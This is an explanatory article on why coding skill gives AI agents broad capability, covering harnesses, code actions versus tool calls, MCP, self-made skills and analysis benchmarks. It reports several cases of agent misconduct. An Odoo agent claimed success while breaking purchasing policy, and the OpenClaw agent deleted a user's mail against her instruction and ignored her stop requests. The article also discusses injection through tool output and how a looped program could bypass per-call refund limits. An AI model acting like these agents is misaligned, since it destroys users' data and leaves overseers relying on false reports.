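# Programming skill as a source of broad AI capability over digital and physical systems

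## What does it mean to say that coding skill gives broad capability?

A language model is an AI system that developers train to predict text, including program code, and then train further to carry out tasks. Most people first used these models as chatbots, but since 2025 the same models have also run inside coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can read and write files, run commands and execute programs they have just written. The companies built these products for programmers, but people soon tried them on tax returns, spreadsheets and travel plans. This led to the larger claim that an AI system that programs well can do most of what computers can do, and that computers now control a great deal. How far the claim holds depends partly on how well models write code, but also on factors that have little to do with code.

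### From chatbot to coding agent

A chatbot takes in text and returns text. Someone who asks one how to find unpaid invoices will get a method, perhaps with a short program, and must then run the program and paste any errors back into the chat. Willison, in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, says coding agents changed this by running and testing the code themselves. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), economists at OpenAI and three universities, make a similar distinction in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, their analysis of Codex usage. A chatbot generates responses, while an agentic tool can use other software, inspect files, run commands and create or modify documents.

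An agent here is a language model run in a loop, in which it acts, receives the result and chooses its next action. The surrounding software, called the harness, gives the model its tools, memory and permissions and keeps the loop running. The model produces only text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run one ready-made function, such as "read this file". The harness recognises the call, runs the function and adds the output to the model's next input.

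Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK* reduces the cycle to gathering context, taking action, verifying the work and repeating. The model needs tools to do this, because without them it can only reply in text. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a user asks Claude to fix failing software tests. Claude runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the two relevant files, edits one and runs the tests again. All three pass, so Claude writes a closing message with no tool call, which ends the loop.

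The shell is the most important tool for a coding agent. It is a program that accepts typed commands and has the operating system carry them out. In Hyperdimensional's *Among the Agents*, Dean Ball gives non-programmers the example of a single typed line that finds a document and replaces every "AGI" in it with "transformative AI", which would otherwise mean opening folders, a text editor and a search box. Another line, only a few characters long, deletes everything in the user's home directory without asking for confirmation. Because the shell can start almost any program on the machine, it gives the agent access to most other tools. Willison quotes Barry Zhang of Anthropic as saying of the company's work on general agents that "bash + filesystem were all we needed" (bash is a common shell).

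Programs can also use APIs and drivers to act on things beyond the machine's own files. An API, or application programming interface, is a documented set of commands that one program can use to read from or control another program or a device. A bank's API might return a list of transactions, and an accounting package's API might create an invoice. A driver is software that translates a computer's commands into signals a device can act on, and translates the device's readings back into data. When somebody prints a letter, a driver turns the page into instructions for the printer's motors and ink.

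### One task from start to finish

For example, a small design studio might have a list of last quarter's 60 invoices in one file and its bank statement in another, and the owner might ask a coding agent which invoices are unpaid.

The agent lists the folder and reads the first few lines of each file to find out what the columns contain. It then writes a script, a short program in Python, that checks each invoice for a deposit of the same amount within 45 days and prints every invoice without a match. When the agent runs the script from the shell, it stops immediately with the error "could not convert string to float: '1,250.00'". The amounts in the bank's file have a comma after the thousands, which Python does not accept when it converts text to a number. The harness passes the message back to the model, the model adds a line that removes the commas, and the second run produces a list of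 nine unpaid invoices.

The count of nine is wrong because one client paid two invoices with a single transfer, and a bank fee left three other transfers $15 short each. The script ran as written, so it gave no error message. A careful agent would check the statement for deposits that match no invoice, find four, compare them with the leftover invoices and loosen the matching rule, which cuts the list of unpaid invoices from nine to four. A less careful agent would report all nine, and the owner would send reminders for five invoices that clients had already paid.

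Python reported the comma, which was a programming fault. The combined payment was a bookkeeping matter that an agent would catch only by checking for it. The owner had also put both files in the folder beforehand. To fetch the statement and email the reminders itself, the agent would have needed access to her bank account and email.

### The argument in four premises

OpenAI gives the argument in its shortest form in OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app*: "everything is controlled by code", so an agent that gets better at code becomes more capable across all technical and knowledge work. Anthropic has planned its products along similar lines. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, told the reporter in Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*, that the company meant to develop strong coding first, as the basis for sophisticated tool use, and to extend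 the result to a wider public afterwards. Both companies sell coding agents. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. A program can operate any system that accepts programmed commands.
2. The model can write and repair programs for interfaces it has not met before.
3. Many valuable outcomes lie behind such interfaces.
4. Someone gives the model access, and the commanded action produces the intended outcome.

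It is almost true by definition that a program can operate whatever accepts programmed commands, but a system accepts only the commands its makers chose to offer. A bank's API may list transactions but have no command for disputing one. Interfaces also break, and they limit how many requests a user can send. Ball finds agents sloppy about this. Unless he directs them to study the documentation, they tend to assume that an API is robust, and the service ends up blocking them for exceeding its limits.

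One test of whether models can cope with unfamiliar interfaces comes from *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026), which set up a fictional company inside Odoo, a business package that handles sales, stock, purchasing and staff records in one database. The agent had a shell, a database login and rudimentary examples of five of Odoo's data types, but not the full documentation, so it had to map the system by querying it. On ten easy tasks, such as entering a customer's order or picking the cheapest supplier, it reliably scored above 80% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken. This is good evidence that a coding agent can manage without a purpose-built connection, but weaker evidence about interfaces the model has not met, because Odoo is popular software with public code and the model had very likely seen some of it in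 training.

It is much harder to settle how many valuable outcomes can be reached through programmable interfaces. Ivanov and colleagues write that knowledge work "takes place entirely in software", which seems too strong. The studio's invoices are in software, but a client still has to decide to pay them. Programming suits the agent loop unusually well because a program can be run and its tests either pass or fail. Willison leaves open how many other kinds of knowledge work suit the loop at all.

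The premise about access and outcome contains two conditions, and either can fail on its own. OpenAI's app limits access by default, letting Codex edit only the folder or branch it is working in and requiring it to ask before running a command that needs the network. Other companies may also limit access, and Hyperdimensional predicts that those with a proprietary service or dataset to protect will obstruct agents for years.

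One of the harder Odoo tasks came with a policy to order only from American vendors. The database had a country field for every vendor, but the agent wrote code that checked whether the vendor's name contained words like "American" or "Northern". The code ran but did not enforce the policy. In another run, the agent had to scrap circuit boards with condensation damage. It assumed that such boards must be in a fridge, searched for a fridge location that did not exist, and concluded from the empty result that somebody had already thrown the boards away. Ivanov and colleagues found that scores fell as tasks had more constraints, yet the agent almost always reported success. They attribute this to uneven feedback, since the agent gets an immediate error when it misspells a field name but no error when it breaches company policy.

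Access can even make matters worse. In February 2026 Summer Yue asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to delete, and told it to take no action until she said so. The inbox was so large that the harness had to condense the earlier conversation, and the condensed version left out her instruction. The agent began deleting her mail, and every command it issued worked. Her messages telling it to stop had no effect, and, according to the account Willison reproduces, she had to run to the computer to halt it.

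### Multiplying the premises

The conclusion needs all four premises at once. Perfect programs achieve nothing in a system the model can't log in to, and full access to a bank account does no good if the program pays the wrong supplier. For a single task the chain is a product of conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

P(success) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

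The following figures are invented and measure nothing. Say the chance is 0.95 that the system accepts the commands the task calls for, 0.9 that the model can write a working program for it, 0.8 that the outcome somebody wants really does lie behind that interface, and 0.5 that the model gets access and the action has its intended effect. Then

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.342

or about 34%. Three of the four numbers look comfortable, and the task still fails about two times in three.

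A product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor, so the 0.5 for access and effect caps the total at 50% however high the other factors rise. Making the model a flawless programmer, which raises that factor from 0.9 to 1, increases the total only to 38%. The same increase in the weakest factor, from 0.5 to 0.6, brings the total to 41% and leaves much more room for improvement. Forecasts that extrapolate from coding scores alone therefore call for caution, because those scores mainly reflect programming skill, which may already be high.

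The simple product leaves out retries. If a model writes the right program 60% of the time on a first attempt, three independent attempts would raise that to about 94%, provided an error message marks each failure. Real attempts are not independent, but retrying clearly helps with faults that produce errors. It helps far less with other problems. A wrong list of unpaid invoices produces no error message to prompt a retry. A refused permission does produce a message, and according to Anthropic, Claude typically then tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed, but better code may not reverse the refusal.

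Something like a weakest link shows up even in software firms, where coding agents should have the easiest time. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) estimated the effects of AI coding tools from the different dates at which 718 firms adopted them. Coding productivity rose, but software output did not rise in proportion. For agents, the economists trace the shortfall to code review, when somebody checks a change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

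### Claims that run together

The argument "AI can code, so AI can do almost anything on a computer" contains three separate claims, and people often cite evidence for one as evidence for another.

The claim that code is a general medium is about computers, and it was true in 1990, when no AI system could write a useful business program. A modern example is Claude, which creates Excel, PowerPoint and Word files by writing Python scripts that build them, as Anthropic explains.

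The claim that models are competent at coding is about the models themselves, and it dates quickly. *November Inflection* (2026) places a turning point in November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Its author, who had been programming for almost four decades, stopped writing code by hand around that time. Such testimony is worth taking seriously as evidence about programming, but it has little bearing on whether an agent can follow a company's purchasing rules.

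The claim that competence yields results in the world also depends on the model's circumstances, such as who grants it access, whether anything flags its mistakes, and what other people do next. The Odoo failures and the review bottleneck are relevant to this claim, but neither casts doubt on code as a medium.

People often add to these three the idea that training a model on code improves its general reasoning. This may be true, but the argument does not depend on it. The studio's agent matched invoices by running a script, and it could have done so even if reading code had never improved its reasoning about anything else. A model that did reason better because of code would still need tools to open the studio's files. Whether an agent should act by writing programs, as the experimental agent CodeAct does, or by choosing from ready-made functions is also a separate question, about design.

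### Hashim's test

The journalist Shakeel Hashim made the case for a general audience in early 2026, in Transformer's *Claude Code is about so much more than coding*. He argues that people think of coding as a specialist trade, when code is just the language people use to instruct computers. If a task can be done digitally, he thinks there is a very good chance that Claude Code can do it.

His evidence is two weeks of his own use, and he has no coding experience. Claude Code went through his bank statements and invoices and drafted his tax filing, by his account without mistakes. It picked a date for theatre tickets by checking his calendar and the availability on the theatre's website. It built automations that he expects to save his team about half a day a week in total, and it planned a holiday using hundreds of restaurant recommendations from an influencer's Instagram page. He compares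 it to "someone smart on their first day of work".

These reports come from one user, Hashim, who chose the tasks and judged the results himself. He lists no failures and doesn't explain how he checked the tax draft. Nolan mentions similar feats by people without a programming background, but two of her three examples are theatre tickets and taxes, so they may be the same stories. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, about a fifth of them knowledge workers rather than developers, but this count doesn't measure how often the work came out right.

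Hashim's question is a good test of whether software can do a task. It leaves out access because the bank statements, calendar and computer were all his to share. An accounts clerk who wanted the same help with an employer's ledger would first need permission from whoever controls the login. Hashim had also connected Claude Code to an extension that controls a web browser, so the agent could use websites through their ordinary pages, without an API. This widens the range of tasks that count as digital, but it also means that some of what he credits to coding may owe as much to the extension.

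## Why act by writing code instead of calling ready-made tools?

An agent can use a company's purchasing system in two ways. It can make tool calls, each of which has the harness run one ready-made function. Or it can write a code action, a short program that calls the same functions and runs as a single step. Most harnesses also use a tool call to deliver a code action, but the tool runs whatever program it receives, so the practical difference is how much work fits into one step. If code actions work better, programming skill will help an agent with jobs that people don't usually think of as programming, such as choosing a supplier.

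### Fifty suppliers

Suppose a furniture maker asks an agent to find the lowest price in dollars for 1,000 hinges. Fifty overseas suppliers sell them and quote in five currencies. The agent has one function that lists the suppliers, another that fetches a supplier's quote and a third that looks up an exchange rate.

If the model makes one tool call per turn (one run of the model, from reading its input to finishing its output), it needs one turn for the list, 50 for the quotes, five for the exchange rates and one for the answer, for a total of 57. Many models can now request several calls in the same turn, which cuts the total to four turns. But all 50 quotes still go into the model's input, and the model has to convert and compare the prices in its own text, where it can easily make mistakes.

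As a code action, the same task might look like this:

```python
rates, best = {}, None
for supplier in list_suppliers("hinge"):
    quote = get_quote(supplier, quantity=1000)
    if quote["stock"] < 1000:
        continue
    currency = quote["currency"]
    if currency not in rates:
        rates[currency] = get_rate(currency, "USD")
    price = quote["price"] * rates[currency]
    if best is None or price < best[1]:
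        best = (supplier, price)
print(best)
```

The program prints one supplier and one price, and the model passes them on to the owner. That makes two turns, and it would still be two with 500 suppliers.

The loop does the repetition that took 50 tool calls. The variable `rates` stores each exchange rate after the first lookup, so the program never looks up the same one twice. The condition on stock drops suppliers who can't fill the order, without another call to the model. If one quote has no price, Python stops with the error "KeyError: 'price'". The model can then add a line that skips that supplier and run the program again, which brings the total to three turns.

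Some mistakes produce no error message, as with the studio's invoices. If one supplier gives a price per hinge while the others price the whole order, the program will pick that supplier, whereas a model that had read all fifty quotes might have noticed the odd one. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) recommends code less strongly for tasks where the model should reason about every intermediate result, and for quick lookups with a single tool.

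### The CodeAct experiments

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares Python code with two other formats for writing actions, using 17 language models. In its method, CodeAct, the model writes each action as Python and reads the output or error before acting again. The other formats are a fixed text format and JSON, a standard notation for structured data that models usually use to write tool calls.

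Models might perform better with code because they have read so much of it in training, or because it has loops and variables. To isolate the effect of familiarity, Wang and colleagues asked models for a single correct call on the API-Bank benchmark, where loops and variables were no help. The formats performed similarly, with most models doing about as well or somewhat better with code. The commercial models were also decent at JSON, and the researchers suspect that their makers had trained them for it.

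M3ToolEval, a new benchmark written to test the other explanation, has 82 tasks in areas such as travel planning, finance and web browsing. Most tasks need several calls to several tools, and the model had at most ten turns and no worked examples. GPT-4-1106, an OpenAI model from late 2023, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It averaged 5.5 turns with code and 7.7 with text. Part of that difference comes from the higher success rate, because a run ended as soon as the model answered correctly and could otherwise continue to the tenth turn.

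Many weaker models gained little or nothing from code actions. None of the eight open models solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format, and one of them, Llama 2 13B, solved none. Claude Instant, a small commercial model, did worse with code (20.7%) than with JSON (31.7%). Loops are of little use to a model that can't work out what the task requires. All 17 models are now long out of date, but the test suggested that code actions help on tasks with many steps, and only once a model is good enough to use them.

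### When the menu gets too long

Code actions attracted new interest in late 2025, mainly because agents had so many tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, lets developers connect an agent to outside software without building a separate link for each pairing. A service offers its tools through a program called an MCP server, and the harness usually puts a description of every tool into the model's input. That input must fit in the model's context window, which is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In one setup that Anthropic describes, the descriptions of 58 tools from five servers take up about 55,000 tokens before the user asks for anything.

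Tool results also take up room in the model's context. Anthropic's November 2025 post on code execution with MCP describes an agent that fetches a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attaches it to a customer record in Salesforce. With tool calls, the model reads the whole transcript and then writes it out again, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. A program can instead hold the transcript in a variable and pass it directly to Salesforce. The approach in the post also stores tool descriptions as files, so that the agent opens only those it needs. Anthropic puts the overall reduction at 98.7%, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000.

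That figure comes from a single worked example. When the company tested programmatic tool calling, its product version of the idea, on complex research tasks, average token use fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose modestly, from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a public benchmark for AI assistants. Anthropic's current documentation, *Programmatic tool calling*, also reports gains on two benchmarks of multistep web research.

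Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had published a similar method in September 2025. *Code Mode*, by Varda and Pai, converts the tools of an MCP server into a programming interface and has the model write code against it. Varda and Pai argue that this helps because models have seen code from millions of real projects, but only contrived examples of tool calls. They give no test results, and the API-Bank experiment suggests that familiarity alone makes little difference. There is more evidence for their other argument, that a program needn't send every result back through the model.

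Carey's *Code Mode*, a later Cloudflare post under the same name, applies the method to the company's entire API, which has more than 2,500 endpoints (addresses that each accept one kind of request). The model gets two tools, one to search the API's description with code and one to run code against the API. Together they take about 1,000 tokens, whereas a separate tool for every endpoint would take 1.17 million. No model could take in that many, so the benefit is better understood as access to an API that wouldn't otherwise fit than as a 99.9% cut in cost. By March 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026), the method was on by default in the company's product for combining MCP servers.

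Some programmers skip MCP. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, finds that coding agents can reach the same goals more effectively with command-line programs and code libraries. Carey objects that this requires a shell, which not every agent has and which gives an attacker much more to exploit.

### Comparisons with newer models

Anthropic and Cloudflare both sell services that run the code, so independent tests are useful. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers (2026) compared code with JSON calls on 14 models and 309 tasks from BFCL, a standard benchmark of function calling. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 72.2% to 82.8%. But the average over all 14 was slightly lower with code, at 77.0% against 78.6%, because three OpenAI models did 20 to 27 points worse. They kept writing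 the characters "\n" where the program needed a line break, and Python rejected the result. Patel and colleagues attribute this to older model generations, but one of the three, GPT-5.4-mini, came out in March 2026, seven months after the smaller GPT-5-nano, which did not have the problem.

On the simplest single-call tasks, code and JSON were again within a few points of each other. Larger differences appeared when a task needed many calls at once. Claude Sonnet 5 handled up to 70 simultaneous JSON calls perfectly, began to leave some out at 72 and failed completely at 100, while its programs still made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 calls in both formats, so the limit isn't inherent to JSON. Code used more tokens than JSON for small batches and fewer for batches above about 26 calls.

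The functions in this test only returned the values that the model had sent them. A model could therefore score well by formatting its requests correctly, without having to use a real result in the next step, which is where writing a program should help most.

Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, filled part of that gap with a simulated company that had 42 working tools for things such as invoices, inventory and calendars. After each task, a checker inspected the state of the simulated company rather than relying on the model's account of what it had done. Rai ran three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 119 tasks and varied whether the models were told what each function returned, such as a list of invoices with an amount and date for each.

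| Share of tasks solved | Tool calls | Code, return values described | Code, return values not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

With good tool descriptions, code used 70% to 90% fewer tokens and clearly raised success for Qwen and Nemotron, though Gemma's small gain could be chance. Without them, Gemma and Nemotron did worse writing code than making ordinary tool calls. This is probably because a model calling tools one at a time sees each result before deciding what to do with it, while a model writing a program must know the result's structure in advance. Rai allowed only three program runs per task, and an agent with more attempts could print a sample result first. So good tool descriptions may matter as much as the choice between code and tool calls, at least for weaker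 models.

In a smaller trial with ten tasks, Rai gave Qwen 2,000 tools. The tool descriptions overflowed the context window, and Qwen failed all ten tasks. When it wrote code instead, it solved nine. Rai worked alone, wrote the descriptions himself and used simulated tools, so the effects may not be the same size with real services.

Planning a whole program in advance is a disadvantage on tasks that change along the way. In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) connected three older OpenAI models to ten real MCP servers. Writing code took far fewer turns and tokens than calling tools step by step, and produced results of similar quality on most tasks. But it did worse on some tasks involving three servers, typically because the program lacked a branch for something that came up. Step-by-step calls also suited open-ended work, such as deciding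 which search results are relevant, because the model could adjust after each call.

Coding agents seem to succeed about as often when they act by writing code as when they call ready-made tools. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, replaced all the built-in tools of Claude Code and Codex with a single tool that runs code. Success rates changed by less than three percentage points. Compared with the cheapest alternative set of tools, costs fell by 24.6% for Claude Code on computing tasks and by 19.9% for Codex on changes to existing software. Costs were 14.4% higher for Claude Code on changes to existing software, but that difference could be due to chance and came mostly from failed runs.

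For a strong model, code actions mostly make long tasks more efficient and very large sets of tools usable. They seldom enable the model to do a simple task that it would otherwise fail.

### What a fixed menu protects

A manager can read a fixed list of tools and know everything the agent can do with them. The log is also easy to check, because each entry shows which function the model called and the values it sent. A program is harder to judge because its effects may depend on data it fetches while running, so a reviewer has to consider cases that may never come up. Felendler and colleagues add that code execution gives attackers more openings, because text returned by a tool can influence the next program the model writes. Anthropic acknowledges that running such code safely requires a sandbox (an isolated environment), resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls avoid.

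A ready-made tool can also enforce business rules. Suppose a shop gives its agent a refund function that rejects any amount over $200 and any order older than 30 days. The function enforces this policy even if the model misunderstands it. If the shop instead gives the agent a login to the order database, the agent can write a program that marks any order as refunded, and the policy holds only if the model knows it and programs it correctly. The Odoo agent that searched vendors' names for "American" had this sort of freedom. A function that returned only permitted vendors would have prevented that mistake.

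A ready-made refund function can't split a refund between two credit cards unless its programmer planned for that. Somebody has to foresee each use, write the function, and keep it up to date. Avoiding that work is much of the appeal of letting an AI write its own code.

A shop can get some of the benefits of both code and ready-made tools. In the sandbox that Varda and Pai describe, a program has no internet access and can reach only the tools that somebody has connected, so it would still have to use the refund function to issue a refund. But a $200 limit on each refund wouldn't stop a program from looping through 500 refunds of $199 in a single step, $99,500 altogether, so the function would also need a limit on the total. Anthropic has developers mark which functions a program may call. The shop could mark the functions that read orders but not the refund function, so that each refund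 remains a separate tool call.

Cloudflare's server for its own API gives agents a code tool instead of a fixed list of operations. The code can call any endpoint covered by the permissions that the user approves when connecting the agent. This saves Cloudflare from writing thousands of tools, but an agent permitted to change firewall rules can weaken the firewall as well as strengthen it.

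## Can a model build its own tools and automate analysis?

A code action is normally discarded after it runs. If the agent saves the program instead, it has a new tool that it can use the next time the same job comes up. An agent that kept doing this would depend less and less on tools built by people. Current models can write such programs without much trouble, but they find it harder to judge whether a program is worth keeping and whether its answers are right.

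### Saving a script for next time

Suppose the design studio checks its invoices every month. By the third month, the agent's log shows it writing much the same matching script again, a sign that a tool would help. The agent turns the script into a function that accepts any invoice file and any bank statement. It tests the function on last quarter's files, where the owner already knows that four invoices were unpaid. If the function finds those four, the agent saves it with a description such as "matches invoices to bank deposits, including combined payments". The next month, the agent finds the function by its description and runs it.

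A tool pays for itself when

build cost < number of uses × saving per use

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent uses 40,000 tokens to match the invoices from scratch but only 4,000 to run the saved function and check the result. Each use saves 36,000 tokens. If generalising, testing and describing the function takes 90,000 tokens, two uses don't save enough to make up for it (72,000), but three do (108,000). If the agent overlooks the tool half the time, the average saving drops to 18,000 tokens a month, and the tool takes more than five months to produce a net saving. Any repairs, such as after the bank changes its file format, add to the 90,000 tokens.

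The rule leaves out mistakes. A fault that slipped past the test will now recur every month.

### Minecraft and after

*Voyager* (2023) tried tool-making in the video game Minecraft. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), one agent chose the next task, a second wrote JavaScript code to carry it out, and a third checked the result and sent failures back with feedback. The system saved working programs in a library and later retrieved them by comparing their meaning with that of the new task. In a new world with unfamiliar tasks, Voyager completed 11 of 12 attempts even without the library, so the library mainly made it faster there. The library also helped AutoGPT, a weaker agent that hadn't written any of its programs.

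*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023) split the work between two models. GPT-4, the stronger and more expensive one, wrote a Python function for each type of problem, and GPT-3.5 used that function on new cases. The pair performed about as well as GPT-4 did when it handled both roles, at a much lower cost.

Anthropic brought the idea to everyday products in October 2025 with skills, which it describes in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). A skill is a folder with a file of instructions and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. At startup the agent sees only each skill's name and description, and it opens the rest when a task seems to call for it. Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF forms with a Python script that lists a form's fields. Claude can run the script without reading the script or the PDF into its context. The company hopes agents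 will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

### Skills that models write for themselves

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how close agents are to that. It has 87 tasks in eight fields, most of which would take a human specialist at least an hour. Human contributors supplied the skills, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer to a specific task. The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and harness three times on every task, with and without the skills, and a fixed program checked the results.

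The human-supplied skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In one task, agents had to identify flood risk from US Geological Survey river data. A skill that named the survey's standard statistical method and the functions that compute it raised the success rate from 1.9% to 68.5%. Agents gained the most in natural science (28.8 percentage points) and much less in software engineering (11.6 points), where they presumably needed less help.

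On three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills in one session and use them in a fresh one. All three scored lower with their own skills than with none. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 fell from 43.0% to 34.9%, Codex with GPT-5.5 from 46.8% to 35.5%, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro from 36.0% to 24.5%. The human-supplied skills had raised all three above 60%.

Part of this drop came from how the test was set up. In 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues audited, the agent never opened the skills it had been given. In Claude Code, the agent sometimes used up the run writing the skill and didn't finish the task. According to *SoK* (2026), the average loss in the benchmark's first version was only 1.3 points. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), self-written skills also usually didn't help with investment tasks, but the agent had only 12 turns to write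 a skill, reload it and solve the task. The safest reading is that a model's first draft of a skill provides roughly no benefit.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolve Where It Matters*, got the same result for first drafts but a much better one for revised skills. Across three benchmarks, GPT-5.5 solved 88 of 207 tasks without a skill and 90 with its own first draft. It solved 143 after revising each failed skill up to five times. The researchers' method labelled every instruction by whether the agent had followed it, which helped to separate bad advice from good advice that the agent had ignored.

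Some of that gain comes from having more attempts. When the researchers ran the unrevised drafts five more times on SkillsBench, the drafts passed 48 of the 87 tasks at least once, compared with 59 for the revised skills. But the revised skills also did better on repeat runs, passing an average of 22 of the 52 tasks that the first drafts had failed, compared with seven for the drafts. The larger caveat is that Tan and colleagues revised and scored each skill on the same task, and the agent could see from the benchmark's own checker whether each revision had passed. Most offices don't have a program that can check whether an agent's report is correct.

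Without any such feedback, revision makes skills worse. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models to improve expert-written skills thirty times in a row without running them. The pass rate on SkillsBench was 7.1 points lower after the first rewrite and 14.6 points lower after the thirtieth. The researchers also had each model write ten skills from the topic alone, to see what it would write unaided. The thirty rewrites kept 84.2% of the expert's points that appeared in all ten, but only 23.1% of those that appeared in none. So the models mostly deleted what they didn't already know, which was the most valuable part.

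These experiments provide more evidence about written know-how than about programs. Li and colleagues found that about 60% of the public skills they could download consist of a single instruction file, and Tan and colleagues left bundled scripts unchanged. A function is easier to test than a page of advice, at least when there is a case with a known answer, such as the studio's four unpaid invoices.

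Agents also have to find the right skill. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that good skills helped much less when agents had to pick them out from distracting ones or search a collection of 34,000. If an agent adds to its library with every task, its best tools could become harder to find.

### Reasoning saved as a fixed program

A saved tool still needs a model to choose and run it. For routine work, the model can write the whole procedure as a program, including the decisions about what to do, and ordinary software can then run it with no model involved. Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Compiled AI*. Two of the lead authors work at XY.AI Labs, which has an interest in the approach. The model writes a short function inside a ready-made template, and the system checks it for security holes and syntax errors, runs it on test cases and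 compares its output with known answers. If the function fails, the model tries again.

The compiled programs completed 96% of 400 function-calling tasks. Writing the program took 9,600 tokens once, while asking a model each time would use roughly 550 tokens per transaction, so the two approaches break even at about 17 transactions (9,600 ÷ 550). After 1,000 transactions, the compiled version had used 57 times fewer tokens.

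The program is also faster because it doesn't have to wait for a model to respond, and it gives the same output for the same input. By contrast, Trooskens and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model's accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. If an auditor asks why the system rejected a claim, somebody can point to the line of code responsible.

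Fixed programs work less well on messy input. To process 5,680 scanned invoices with many different layouts, the researchers' program had to call a model to read each one. It extracted 80.0% of the key fields correctly, the same rate as the model achieved when asked directly. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes a method for turning records of agents' work in IT operations into reusable procedures. With this method, a task takes 10,000 to 50,000 tokens when agents run it, 1,000 to 5,000 when a program calls a model for certain steps, and none when the program runs alone.

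*Agentic Compilation* (2026) applies the method to websites and calculates that the model's cost stays constant however often the program runs, but this holds only while the website stays the same. After a redesign, the program may fail or click the wrong button, and someone then has to use the model again to fix it.

### Data too large to read

No model can read a file with 10 million rows, but a program can add up a column and print the total. The agent looks at the first few rows, writes a query, reads the short result and writes another query. This works for anything code can calculate, but not directly for a question like "which complaint grew fastest this year?" across a million customer messages, because somebody has to understand each message before a program can count the complaints.

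*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) combines the two kinds of work. Its system, called an RLM, stores the whole input as a variable in a Python session. The main model receives only the input's length, its first few characters and instructions for accessing the rest, whereas CodeAct gives the model the full input. The main model writes code that cuts the input into pieces and can call another model on each piece. For the complaints, the code would loop through the messages, have the second model categorize each one, store the categories in a list and count them by month. The main model receives only the beginning of any printed output, which keeps its context from filling up. It finishes by storing the answer in a reserved variable.

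The table compares several ways of giving GPT-5 long inputs. OpenCode is an ordinary coding agent, and the RLM used the smaller GPT-5-mini for its extra calls.

| Score out of 100 | Questions about a codebase | Research across 1,000 documents | Labelling and counting entries | Comparing pairs of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, input in the prompt | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
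| RLM, no calls to other models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM with calls to GPT-5-mini | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

The document collections contained 6 to 11 million tokens, far more than GPT-5's context window could hold. Most of the improvement there came from keeping the text outside the model and searching it with code. A coding agent with the text in a file did this just as well. Calling other models from within a loop added only three or four points on the documents and the codebase. It added 20 points on labelling and counting and 14 on comparing pairs, tasks where the answer depends on nearly every entry. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may need less of this help, but any context window has a limit.

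### Scores on data analysis

*DataSpace* (2026) gives agents 410 tasks in which they answer questions using workspaces of mixed data, and a checker verifies the answers. Grok 4.5 solved 66.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol 64.6%, while four other models did worse. All six failed on the same 76 tasks. One weaker model's score ranged from 31.0% to 46.3% depending on the harness, the software around the model.

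*AvalancheBench* (2026) contains 58 questions in three linked sets about text, images and documents from a simulated business. The best of five set-ups scored 0.82 out of 1. Later questions can reuse earlier results, as in a real report, so one mistake can spoil several answers.

KramaBench has 104 tasks that require an agent to find and combine files from large, untidy collections. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.723 using DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the paper's own harness, compared with 0.532 for the best existing harness with the same model. Giving the agent the right files raised its score only to 0.747, so finding the data was a small part of the problem.

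### Code that runs and gives the wrong answer

Yan and colleagues also looked at how analyses fail. Across three benchmarks, an earlier agent called DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of them, it gave an answer that looked normal, like the studio's list of nine unpaid invoices.

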